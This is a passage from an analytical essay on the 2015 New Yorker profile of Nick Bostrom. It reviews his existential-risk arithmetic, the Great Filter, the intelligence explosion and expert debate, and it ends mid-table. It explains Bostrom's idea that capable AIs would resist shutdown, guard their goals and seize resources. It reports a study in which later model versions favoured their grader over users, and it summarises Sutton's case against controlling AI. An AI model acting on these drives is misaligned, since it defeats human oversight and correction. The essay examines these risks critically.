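# "The Doomsday Invention": The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Nick Bostrom

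## The article, its subject and the moment it appeared

*The Doomsday Invention*, by Raffi Khatchadourian (2015), is a profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the research group he ran at the University of Oxford. The New Yorker printed it across sixteen pages of its November 23, 2015 issue, in "A Reporter at Large", its section for long reported pieces. The subtitle was "Will artificial intelligence bring us utopia or destruction?", and the magazine's website has also carried the piece as "The Philosopher of Doomsday". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an unlikely best-seller the year before, prompted the profile. In it, he argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction.

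The article was online at least six days before the issue date. Conn (2015) drew attention to it on November 17 in *From The New Yorker*, on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from AI. Bostrom was on the institute's science advisory board.

Khatchadourian had joined The New Yorker as a fact-checker in 2003 and become a staff writer in 2008. His earlier work there included profiles of Adam Gadahn, an American who became a spokesman for al-Qaeda, and Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, as well as an investigation of the US Army's drug experiments on its soldiers.

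### Bostrom and *Superintelligence*

Bostrom was forty-two when the article came out. He grew up in Helsingborg, on the southern coast of Sweden. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists degrees in philosophy and physics, a thesis in computational neuroscience, a doctorate from the London School of Economics, two years of lecturing at Yale and an Oxford post from 2003. In the 1990s he became active in transhumanism, a movement that advocates using technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death.

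*Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing about threats to human survival. Other chapters covered subjects such as bioengineering and nanotechnology, but the AI chapter kept growing until he moved it into a separate file. Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's first researchers, gives the same account in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) and dates the start of the project to 2009. He calls his text an epitaph for the institute and acknowledges that it is not unbiased. Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September.

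Famous readers helped the book considerably. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, promoted it on Twitter and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Bill Gates recommended it during a talk in China. Khatchadourian adds that the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit received it as an important work. He groups the physicist Stephen Hawking with them, but writes only that Hawking "echoed" the book's warning, which is weaker than endorsing the book. None of the five was an AI researcher, and Khatchadourian observes almost immediately that the people who saw no problem tended to be those working in the field.

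In both the book and the article, a *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, from science to social skill. *Human-level AI* is a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Khatchadourian often calls this "A.I.", which can confuse readers because he also uses that term for the research field and for the ordinary programs of 2015. When he writes of "solving A.I.", he means reaching human level.

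One supposed route from the lower bar to the higher is an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway process in which a machine improves itself and quickly becomes far more intelligent than people. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, first stated the idea formally in the 1960s. If such a machine appeared, its makers would face the *control problem*, which is how to make a superintelligent machine do what people want. Part of the difficulty is *instrumental goals*, things worth seeking because they help with almost any final aim. A sufficiently capable program built only to win a game might acquire more computing power and prevent anyone from switching it off, without being asked to, because both would help it win.

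Bostrom introduced the term *existential risk* in a 2002 paper. It covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and any permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. A disaster that humanity survives but can never recover from therefore counts. He compares such risks with ordinary ones using *expected value*, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of a thousand lives.

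### The three parts

The first part of the article, "Omens", is mostly a portrait of Bostrom. Khatchadourian visited the institute in 2015 and waited for Bostrom in a hallway between two conference rooms named after Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, Soviet officers who each helped to avert a nuclear war. He also went with Bostrom to buy ingredients for a vegetable smoothie. He interviewed Bostrom, Sandberg and Daniel Hill, a British philosopher who had befriended Bostrom when both were graduate students. The article then turns to extinction, and explains why Bostrom worries more about new technologies than about asteroids and why he would be glad to learn that Mars is sterile.

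The first section opens with AI, then turns for pages to other subjects, including the death of the sun and the apparent absence of alien civilisations. It ends on Bostrom's suggestion that there may be a technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers and that destroys nearly all of them. The heading of part two, "The Machines", follows immediately. Khatchadourian never writes that AI is that technology, but the order suggests it to a reader new to the subject.

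"The Machines" is half a history of AI and half a summary of the book. The history starts in 1955, when three mathematicians and an IBM programmer proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College on machines that would use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Early programs proved theorems and learned to play checkers, but methods that worked in the laboratory failed in everyday settings, and the field fell into the first of several "A.I. winters", periods when the subject was in disrepute. Researchers gave up on building a mind and turned to separate abilities such as vision or speech. Khatchadourian's view is that this retreat left the large questions to outsiders, many of them transhumanists. He mentions one of the most important outsiders, the founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, without naming him. The founder was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by 2015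 had written a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI with Bostrom.

For the part of the article that lays out Bostrom's argument, Khatchadourian drew on documents and interviews with computer scientists, and it includes more people who could contest the argument than any other part. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a former president of the main professional association for AI researchers, described a meeting he had organised at Asilomar, in California, to consider the long-term consequences of the field's success. Two participants, David McAllester and Bart Selman, recalled a mostly sceptical mood; the group asked for more technical work before anyone tried to evaluate the dangers. Khatchadourian also spoke to Edward Feigenbaum and Oren Etzioni, who thought the whole discussion premature, and to Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading textbook, who did not.

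Part three, "Mission Control", returns to Oxford and is told through scenes. Khatchadourian asked to watch the institute's researchers at work. Bostrom was reluctant and hinted at "information hazard", the danger that spreading certain knowledge does harm, but he eventually allowed one session. Half a dozen people met in the Petrov Room to consider whether a catastrophe on the scale of a continent-wide famine could set off political events that ended in extinction, and whether a merely catastrophic risk therefore deserved to be taken as seriously as an existential one. Bostrom organised the problem on a whiteboard. This is the only staff discussion in the article, and it was not about AI. For the institute's methods in general, Khatchadourian relies on what Sandberg and another colleague, the philosopher Toby Ord, told him.

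The rest of the part brings Bostrom's circle and the AI researchers together. It describes a closed meeting that the physicist Max Tegmark hosted in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which led to an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Khatchadourian then travelled to London, where Bostrom addressed a hall of AI researchers at the Royal Society and afterwards talked with Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in the technique behind the field's recent progress. The article closes with Khatchadourian and Bostrom walking through St. James's Park while Bostrom speculates about digital minds and the very distant future.

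### AI in 2015

The article describes the technology in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Near the beginning, Khatchadourian writes that AI systems "can barely guide robots to open doors", and gives this as one reason researchers found Bostrom's fears implausible, but about thirty pages into the web printout he describes a revolution in the technology.

Its cause was deep learning, a way of training neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units and loosely inspired by the brain. Training adjusts the connections until the network can pick out complex patterns in huge quantities of data. Researchers had struggled with the technique for decades. From 2010 they had much more training data and cheap, powerful processors designed for video games, and performance jumped without any profound theoretical breakthrough.

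The clearest figures came from image recognition. On a common test that uses the ImageNet database of photographs, people made errors 5 per cent of the time and Google's network 4.8 per cent. A lead of a fifth of a percentage point on one test is small, and naming the object in a photograph is only a small part of seeing. But the new networks startled the field by how quickly they had overtaken programs that specialists had spent years improving. Google had also shown a network that wrote short captions for pictures, such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top".

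In 2013 the British company DeepMind published a test of a system that played seven Atari video games, instructed only to improve its score. It outperformed every earlier algorithm in six of them and was better than people at three. The system could learn several games, whereas the IBM program that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov could play only chess. Google bought DeepMind within weeks of the results, reportedly for half a billion dollars. At the Royal Society, DeepMind's chief founder, Demis Hassabis, reported success on more than a dozen further Atari games and showed an unpublished trial with a three-dimensional driving game. He also acknowledged that the system was hopeless at tasks that needed long-range planning, knowledge of the world or the ability to wait for a reward, all of which a five-year-old might manage.

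Eleven years later, the door-opening remark and Hassabis's list of failures are badly out of date. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### The institute, 2005 to 2024

FHI owed its existence to James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur turned futurist and philanthropist. According to the journalist Tom Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a book chapter on Bostrom and the institute, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small portion of the money was enough to employ a few people for three years. At first they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, with European Union funding. Sandberg dates the turn towards AI to January 2011, when the institute held its first conference on the subject and Bostrom's early manuscript circulated among the participants.

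Khatchadourian therefore met FHI at a good moment, when the book was a success and larger sums were on the way. Musk had pledged $10 million in grants for AI safety research. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom's institute was helping to evaluate the proposals and, several pages later, that it was about to receive $1.5 million from Musk for a policy unit, but does not comment on the two facts together. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, puts Musk's 2015 donation at £1 million, roughly the same amount. The foundation Open Philanthropy later gave the institute bigger grants, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the institute reached about forty staff in the years just before the pandemic.

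FHI then shrank. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, froze the institute's fundraising and hiring, and a large part of the 2018 grant stayed unspent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024.

Accounts differ on why the Future of Humanity Institute closed. In its farewell statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg more bluntly blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His colleagues had a joke unit of effort, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small, already approved grant into their account.

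The university has said so little that its side is harder to establish. For his November 2024 essay *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough asked detailed questions and received a short general statement about reviewing the best structures for academic research. He did find criticism from people who had worked at FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had run its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter telling Bostrom that he delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. There was also a scandal in January 2023 over a racist email Bostrom had written in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist.

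Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason for the closure was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute, and that when he asked whether the email had played a part, he was told it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him, but Bostrom is still the source for the official explanation. The criticism from former staff makes it hard to blame everything on an obstructive faculty, and the most likely explanation seems to be a long quarrel over administration, with fault on both sides. None of these writers attributes the closure to the institute's conclusions about AI. Bostrom left his Oxford professorship that same year and founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, where he is principal researcher.

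## Bostrom's arguments in the article, checked against his own texts

Bostrom's case for worrying about machines begins with a claim about how much humanity has to lose. He then argues that people will sooner or later acquire nearly every technology they can, including the dangerous ones, before he turns to superintelligence. Khatchadourian broadly keeps this order, and his quotations are mostly reliable. The problems are in his paraphrases, and the worst of them concerns the first argument, which rests on arithmetic.

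### The value of preventing extinction

Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom considers extinction "near-infinitely bad", so even the smallest reduction in its probability is near-infinitely valuable. In the article's example, if there is a 1 per cent chance of a future with "trillions of digital minds thriving across the cosmos", Bostrom values cutting the risk of catastrophe by only 10⁻²⁰ (a hundredth of a billionth of a billionth) at a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives today.

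The calculation comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He first assumes, conservatively, that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living a hundred years. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives, so lowering the probability of catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save an expected hundred million lives. He then allows for space settlement and minds that run on computers, and arrives at 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. For the sake of argument, he gives this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right and shrinks the reduction in risk to 10⁻²⁰.

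| Case | Future lives | Chance the estimate is right | Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, Earth only | 10¹⁶ | taken as given | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Bostrom, space and digital minds | 10⁵² | 10⁻² | 10⁻²⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| The article, with one trillion minds | 10¹² | 10⁻² | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

Bostrom understated his own result by a factor of ten billion. He wrote "a hundred billion times a billion", which is 10²⁰, but his inputs give 10³⁰. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted the sentence in *help me understand this expected value calculation* and could not make sense of the figure. The error doesn't weaken the argument, because the correct number is larger. Khatchadourian copied the figure as Bostrom gave it.

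The article omits Bostrom's figure of 10⁵², and the calculation does not work without it. The same steps applied to a trillion lives yield one ten-billionth of a life. Reading "trillions" as the number of minds alive at any one time does not help much. To reach even the article's total, a trillion minds would have to replace themselves every century for 10³² years, and the universe is a little over 10¹⁰ years old. Readers have to take the conclusion on trust unless they do the multiplication, in which case they will think Bostrom got it wrong.

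The article also leaves out Bostrom's ethical assumptions. He supposes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person exists yet. He calls this a simplified version of one class of moral theories. The rule he draws from it, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He considers it at best a rule of thumb, since there are other moral ends. Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom believes "his work could dwarf the moral importance of anything else", which is a fair inference from the numbers, but Bostrom put it less bluntly.

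The article also omits part of Bostrom's definition of "existential risk", which changes the term's meaning. Khatchadourian divides the future into three panoramas: a posthuman civilisation, extinction or irrecoverable disaster, and "between these extremes" a world in which people go on living much as they do now. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) partly supports this division, because it treats a lasting plateau as a separate family of scenarios. The 2013 paper, however, lists permanent stagnation as one of four classes of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. If humanity survives in comfort but never comes close to the greatest technological capability it could feasibly attain, Bostrom counts the loss as comparable to dying out. Many people who would gladly pay to prevent extinction would not accept that comparison, which the article does not mention.

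The philosopher David Thorstad has since criticised the calculation without disputing its ethics. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he works out what a reduction of 10⁻⁸ would require in the Earth-only case. If the risk of extinction in each century is r, the chance of surviving a billion years is (1 − r)ᴺ, where N is ten million, the number of centuries. For that chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, r has to fall to roughly two in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million; his formula gives about 1.8.) Yet many of the people who worry most about existential risk put it at 15 to 20 per cent for this century alone. By their estimates, a reduction of 10⁻⁸, small as it sounds, would require making the world about a hundred thousand times safer and keeping it that way for a billion years.

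His complaint is that Bostrom uses cumulative risk over the whole future, when people alive now can mostly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, for ever, humanity can expect about four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸, with a billion people alive in each century, then adds about fifty lives, whereas Bostrom's figure for a cut of that size is a hundred million. Starting from 10⁵² possible lives would not close the gap, since hardly any of those lives would ever come about. Oddly, this means that getting through this century is worth less the more dangerous one thinks the coming centuries are.

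The usual reply is that existential risk is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level, which Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis. Bostrom had already given three reasons for it in *The Future of Humanity*: colonies on many planets could not all perish in one disaster, a superintelligence would foresee dangers better than people do, and a civilisation that had survived the discovery of most dangerous technologies would have few left to discover. These are reasonable, but the first cannot support the Earth-only sum, which assumes that nobody leaves Earth. The second makes the value of preventing extinction depend partly on somebody building superintelligence and surviving it. Bostrom's opening argument therefore relies partly on his last one, though the article treats them as separate.

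### The Technological Completion Conjecture and the Great Filter

Khatchadourian quotes the Technological Completion Conjecture exactly. It holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom was more guarded about it than the article suggests. He noted that it would be false if some possible technology were too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or if researchers never developed one that they could have. He added that humanity would not necessarily use the capabilities it obtained.

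He used the conjecture to argue that the present human condition is unlikely to last. For that condition to last, something would have to stop technology at a level not far above today's, and he found no good candidate. Khatchadourian quotes Jaron Lanier calling the whole debate religious, but Bostrom's paper cites a technical objection from Lanier, that software development has run into a barrier of complexity. Bostrom answered that barriers would have to stop biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike. A deliberate halt would have to bind every country and last for tens of thousands of years. On that timescale he is probably right. But the conjecture does not determine when a technology arrives or which comes first, so it is compatible with a delay of fifty years, which might matter a great deal to safety.

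If dangerous technologies are waiting to be discovered, other civilisations should have come across them too, and the article uses this idea to introduce Mars. Its account follows *Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008), and the line about a sterile Mars being "great news" appears in *The dread planet*, a newspaper version from the same month. There are vast numbers of planets on which life might have started, many of them much older than Earth, yet nobody has seen any sign of another civilisation. At least one step between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads through space must therefore be extremely improbable, and this improbability is known as the Great Filter.

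What matters to humanity is whether the filter is behind it or ahead. If life almost never begins, people have already been lucky and the silence of the sky is no threat. If life on Mars had arisen independently, that would suggest that beginning is easy, and the improbable step would more likely come later. Simple microbes would rule out only the earliest steps. A fossil vertebrate would rule out nearly everything up to animals like us, leaving few places for the filter except the future. (Microbes that had travelled between the two planets on a rock would prove nothing, since life would then have begun only once.)

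Bostrom took the term "Great Filter" from the economist Robin Hanson and acknowledged this in his first footnote, but the article never mentions Hanson. Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998) had already listed nine steps, from a suitable star system to an explosion of colonies, and drawn the same conclusion: the easier it was for life to get this far, the bleaker its prospects. Bostrom had a small part in the early discussion. In an August 1996 message also headed *The Great Filter*, Hanson replied to comments from "Niklas Bostrom" on a draft and said he had added one of Bostrom's points, "citing you".

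Khatchadourian also writes of "Great Filters" in the plural, as if each evolutionary hurdle were one. Hanson and Bostrom both describe a single filter, which may consist of several steps. Khatchadourian's example of animals learning to use tools is on Hanson's list. Bostrom preferred steps that seem to have happened only once and took a very long time, such as the evolution of cells with a nucleus from the simplest cells, which took 1.8 billion years.

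Hanson showed why the fairly early appearance of life on Earth is only weak evidence that life arises easily. In his example, someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost every attempt fails. In the rare successes, the last three locks take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, although the last is a hundred times harder than the third. Those who succeed cannot tell from their own timings how lucky they were. Bostrom makes the related point that every observer lives on a planet where intelligent life arose, whether such planets are common or almost non-existent.

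The argument is ingenious and depends heavily on assuming that some civilisation would spread and be visible. It also fits AI badly, although the order of the article suggests a connection. A superintelligence that killed its makers and then went looking for resources would spread through space, and Hanson explicitly counts machine intelligences among the possible colonists. An empty sky is therefore some evidence that this kind of disaster has not happened elsewhere, unless the machines usually destroyed themselves too or did not spread. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom includes destructive superintelligence in a long list of existential risks but does not single it out as the filter.

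### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and people would be left far behind. Khatchadourian quotes the passage well, and includes Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Bostrom cut when he quoted the passage in 2009. Bostrom's quotation includes a sentence that Khatchadourian omits, in which Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

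The word "again" is the weak point, because feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion. Bostrom conceded this in 2009, since researchers make the easiest improvements first. For an explosion, intelligence has to grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. In *Superintelligence* he expressed this as a ratio, which Brundage (2015) explains in a review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*. The rate of improvement equals "optimization power", the effort going in, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making progress. At first people supply the effort, but past a crossover point the machine supplies most of it, so effort rises with intelligence. Growth is then exponential if difficulty stays constant, but only linear if difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence.

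Nobody knew in 2015 how the difficulty would change, and the critics Brundage cites objected to the ratio for different reasons. Hanson thought innovation was too widely distributed for one project to outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, suspected that machines would hit a wall of complexity, as people do. The article raises similar doubts in its account of the Asilomar meeting but doesn't mention that Bostrom had stated the central one himself.

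In the same passage Khatchadourian writes that no programmer had ever "created code that can substantially improve itself". That is no longer true. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrote its own program and tested the results, raising its success rate on a benchmark of real software problems from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model, which did most of the agent's thinking, did not change. AI now also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. This establishes the feedback that Good described. It is still unknown whether that feedback will outpace the rising difficulty of further improvement, but people can now measure this.

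Bostrom also described a route to sudden superintelligence that needs no self-improvement. In the article he imagines researchers working for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot. Because the brains of a village idiot and a genius are almost identical, the next step might be very short, and nobody would have been alarmed until it was too late. The comparison came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, as Brundage notes. In the book Bostrom also uses it to make a slightly different point, that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Both versions assume that one can place minds on a single scale. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted this in a 2015 review, also titled *Superintelligence*, arguing that no single ranking of possible intelligences is obviously the right one. So far, programs that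 write expert code but fumble simple physical tasks support his view.

### Goals and control

Khatchadourian introduces the control problem with the fable that opens Bostrom's book. Some sparrows decide to raise an owl to help and protect them, and put off the question of how to tame it until they have found an egg. Khatchadourian leaves out the few sparrows who stay behind to work on taming and soon find it very hard without an owl to practise on. Bostrom was in much the same position in 2014, working on how to control a superintelligence that did not yet exist.

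The article next describes Eurisko, a program that in 1981 won a national tournament of a naval war game with a fleet of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. When the organisers changed the rules, it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko is a good example of a program finding a strategy that satisfies the rules and appals the other players. But the article gives the program too much credit, because its designer, Douglas Lenat, worked alongside it and put his own share of the victory at about 60 per cent.

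Khatchadourian then turns to a superintelligent game-player and its instrumental goals. Goertzel quotes the two theses behind this. The orthogonality thesis says that how intelligent a machine is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants, so a very intelligent machine need not have goals that people would consider sensible. The instrumental convergence thesis says that a broad spectrum of intelligent agents would pursue the same instrumental goals. Brundage lists five: preserving themselves, keeping their goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology, and acquiring resources.

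The article does not name the orthogonality thesis. It mentions the aim of keeping one's goals intact only as a belief that machines will be "rigidly fixated on their ultimate goals", without giving Bostrom's reason for it. A machine whose goal is to win games, for example, can predict that it will win fewer of them if someone gives it a different goal, so it has grounds to resist the change.

Goertzel was unconvinced. He asked whether "a broad spectrum" means 90 per cent of possible minds or 0.01 per cent, and replied that nobody knows. He also pointed out that people will build a mind and teach it rather than pick one at random. He added that in a contest between machines, one that preserved its goals might lose to one that was free to design any successor it liked. The last objection is clever but not very comforting, since the winner would have no particular reason to care about people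 either. His point about teaching is more serious, and researchers can now test it.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that efforts to shape the character of its Claude models often changed their behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is closer to a patchwork of habits than to a rigid attachment to one goal. But Højmark and colleagues, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), found something nearer to what Bostrom feared. They took versions of an OpenAI model from successive stages of a single training run, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later the version, the more it followed the grader's preference. So the aims of these systems do shift during training, and they can shift towards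 a goal that nobody intended. "Rigidly fixated" is wrong as a description of present models and unproven as a forecast about much more capable ones, though the second finding is a reason not to dismiss the forecast.

Bostrom tells Khatchadourian that an "oracle", a machine that has no goals and only answers questions, might not be safer than one with goals, because there could be "agent-like processes within it". The article gives the example of a machine that is asked whether a DeLorean could travel through time, and uses a police computer to impound one and run the experiment. The example is slightly unfair, since a machine confined to answering yes or no can't use police computers unless somebody gives it access. In practice, somebody usually does, and the companies that released question-answering chatbots soon connected them to the web and to other software, and now sell them as agents.

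## The researchers it quoted and the dispute over timing

Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom's concerns depend largely on "a simple question of timing". The computer scientists he interviewed argued mostly about whether anyone needed to think about superintelligent machines yet. None of them told him that such a machine would be safe.

### The witnesses

Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, was the bluntest. He thought it "ridiculous to talk about such things so early", because AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, sounds just as dismissive near the start of the article, calling the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Much later, he takes a more careful view. He accepted that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions, and had written a short paper on them decades earlier,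 but he had concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively. He wanted evidence about the rate of progress, and said nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I. in the next five to ten years".

Those ten years ended in November 2025. No machine could yet do most human jobs, but chatbots could discuss nearly any subject and write working software, which is at least remotely like AI. Etzioni had some grounds for his confidence in 2015. According to Inverse, his institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test, and none of the 8,000 teams that entered scored above 60 per cent on the multiple-choice questions.

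Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, would not discuss dates. He told Khatchadourian that the debate was "really about religion", and that people were dramatising their beliefs with an end-of-days scenario. That may explain why some people hold the view, but it doesn't address their reasons. The explanation also fits the transhumanists much better than it fits Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and Bostrom's strongest ally in the field.

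Russell warned AI researchers that breakthroughs "can happen overnight", using an example from nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had done much to reveal the energy inside the atom, called the idea of using it as a source of power "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the papers the next day, went for a walk, irritated, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The builders of the atomic bomb used his idea a decade later.

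The story is good evidence that an eminent expert can call something impossible the day before somebody sees how to do it, but weaker evidence about how soon the idea can be made to work. Szilard had his idea in 1933 but knew of no element in which it would work, and Otto Hahn did not split the uranium atom until 1938. In many other cases the breakthrough never came, and Khatchadourian is fair to mention AI's long record of unfulfilled promises before quoting Russell.

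The remaining researchers were unsure. David McAllester, who had led the long-term group at Asilomar, would not say he was 99 per cent certain that the next fifty years were safe, because "that feels like hubris to me". Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon thought the timing depended on how the brain works. AI was very far away if intelligence was a million separate tricks accumulated by evolution, but researchers might work it out if it was some twenty-three general mechanisms working together. Computer vision had started to work without a million tricks, and Mitchell no longer felt that there were "gaping holes".

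The article's clearest test of an expert's timing is a prediction by Tomaso Poggio of MIT. In October 2014, he said that describing the content of an image would take at least another twenty years of basic research. A month later, Google announced a network that captioned images. Poggio replied that the network only associated objects with words and did not understand the images, but then wondered whether human intelligence might be the same thing.

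Khatchadourian reports that Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, gave a 25 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 10 per cent chance that it would never come. The slides for Sutton's January 2015 talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, also give a 50 per cent chance by 2040, which Khatchadourian leaves out. Without that figure, Sutton seems less committed than he was.

The slides also contain an objection to Bostrom that is not in the article. Sutton expected AI fairly soon but thought that trying to control it was a mistake. He wrote that many people in his audience were trying to make slavery work, and that superintelligent slaves would be superintelligent adversaries. He wanted people to share power with the machines, and his first step was "Lose your sense of entitlement". An early arrival date would answer most of the critics Khatchadourian quotes, but it would not answer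 Sutton. However, he never explains in the slides why machines that held more power than people would keep sharing it. He also underestimated how quickly computers would master the board game Go, projecting that one would be world champion in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, fourteen months after the talk.

### Asilomar and Puerto Rico

Khatchadourian uses two meetings to show that opinion was changing. The first was of a panel that Eric Horvitz set up in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The panel met in person at Asilomar in February 2009, after months of discussion by email and telephone.

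The panel was more sceptical than the article suggests. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), Horvitz and his co-chair Bart Selman described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion or any large-scale loss of control. Besides asking for further technical work, the panel proposed telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. Some panellists wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better, but more agreed on studying how to verify the behaviour of complex systems.

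Two of Khatchadourian's details are also slightly off. He attributes the "perception of urgency" around the meeting largely to transhumanists, but Horvitz and Selman wrote "non-experts" and gave the example of a book and a forthcoming film called *The Singularity is Near*. He also writes that Horvitz chose Asilomar for its symbolism, because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic engineering. The chairs acknowledged the symbolism but said they picked it "primarily because it is simply a fabulous place". They added that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers found their own progress rather disappointing.

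In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Horvitz traced the project of that name, a long-running study of AI's effects on society, back to the panel.

The second meeting ran from January 2 to 5, 2015, in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Max Tegmark, the host, told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in people's drinks to prevent fistfights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes a calmer meeting. The organisers barred the press, and nobody could repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. Bostrom, Selman, Elon Musk and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn spoke at a three-hour session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The other sessions covered economics, how and when human-level AI might come, and law and ethics. Horvitz, Selman, Russell and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sat on the organising committee.

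The two meetings drew very different people, which makes the contrast between their moods less telling. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five participants, nearly all established AI researchers, including Etzioni and Mitchell. Only five of the about eighty people in the group photograph from Puerto Rico had been on the Asilomar panel. The photograph includes Musk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Bostrom with at least four colleagues from his institute. Organisations that worried about existential risk partly funded the Puerto Rico meeting, so it was always likely to take that risk more seriously.

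Some researchers had changed their minds, though. Selman, who attended both meetings, wrote in the slides for his Puerto Rico talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the main reason was that "machine perception is starting to work (finally!)". For fifty years researchers had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would supply sight and hearing. Now that this was becoming possible, much of the older work might suddenly become useful. Selman thought this had shifted the views of "a good fraction" of the field, but he saw no consensus about what to do.

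The open letter that came out of the conference was milder still. The organisers announced it on January 11, according to Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), and more than 11,000 people eventually signed. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), mentions neither superintelligence nor human extinction. The signatories asked for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and cited the Asilomar panel as a forerunner. A sceptic could agree to all of this without changing his mind, and Etzioni did sign, as did Mitchell, Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia.

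### The poll

After describing the meetings, Khatchadourian gives the article's one statistic about expert opinion. He writes that the median response in Bostrom's poll gave a fifty-fifty chance of human-level AI by 2050. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a combined median of 2040.

They had sent their questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. It asked respondents by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level AI.

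| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
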